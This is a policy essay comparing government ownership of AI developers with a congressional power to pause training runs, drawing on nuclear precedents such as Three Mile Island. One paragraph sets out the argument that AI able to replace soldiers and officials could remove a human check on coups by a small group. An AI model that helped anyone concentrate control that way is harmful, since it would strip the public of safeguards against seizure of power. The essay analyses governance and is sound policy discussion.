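Taking over the AI companies would be far harder than taking control of nuclear technology was in 1946, when the government already owned the plants. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone is valued at $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of annual federal spending, and it is one of five leading developers. Much of that value depends on staff who could resign, as OpenAI's staff nearly did in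 2023.

Public ownership might not make AI development safer. Safety can suffer when an owner regulates itself, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. France avoids this by having an independent authority supervise its state-owned reactors. A government that bought the AI companies would still need a regulator like this, which it could have created without buying them.

Concentrating control of AI could also make it easier to seize power. A leader who tries normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do these people's work could remove this check, especially if one small group controlled the best systems. Private ownership does not eliminate the danger, because a chief executive could also control those systems. But several companies and a separate government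 are harder to take over than one state laboratory working in secret.

A power to pause AI development would take much less from the owners than public ownership would. Congress would let an official stop a training run or release on stated grounds and for a limited time, subject to court review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no new operating licences for almost a year while it studied the causes, then resumed with stricter requirements. It did this without owning any reactors. The pause applied to every applicant, so none gained an advantage over the others.

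The power to halt an AI model works only if an official uses it in time. At Three Mile Island the danger was visible, whereas an official deciding whether to halt a model may have only a worrying test result, a company that disputes it and a White House anxious about China. A rule that stops development automatically when a model reaches a set hazard level would require less courage from the official, but it would depend much more on a hazard scale that does not exist yet. Neither approach would apply to a laboratory in another country.
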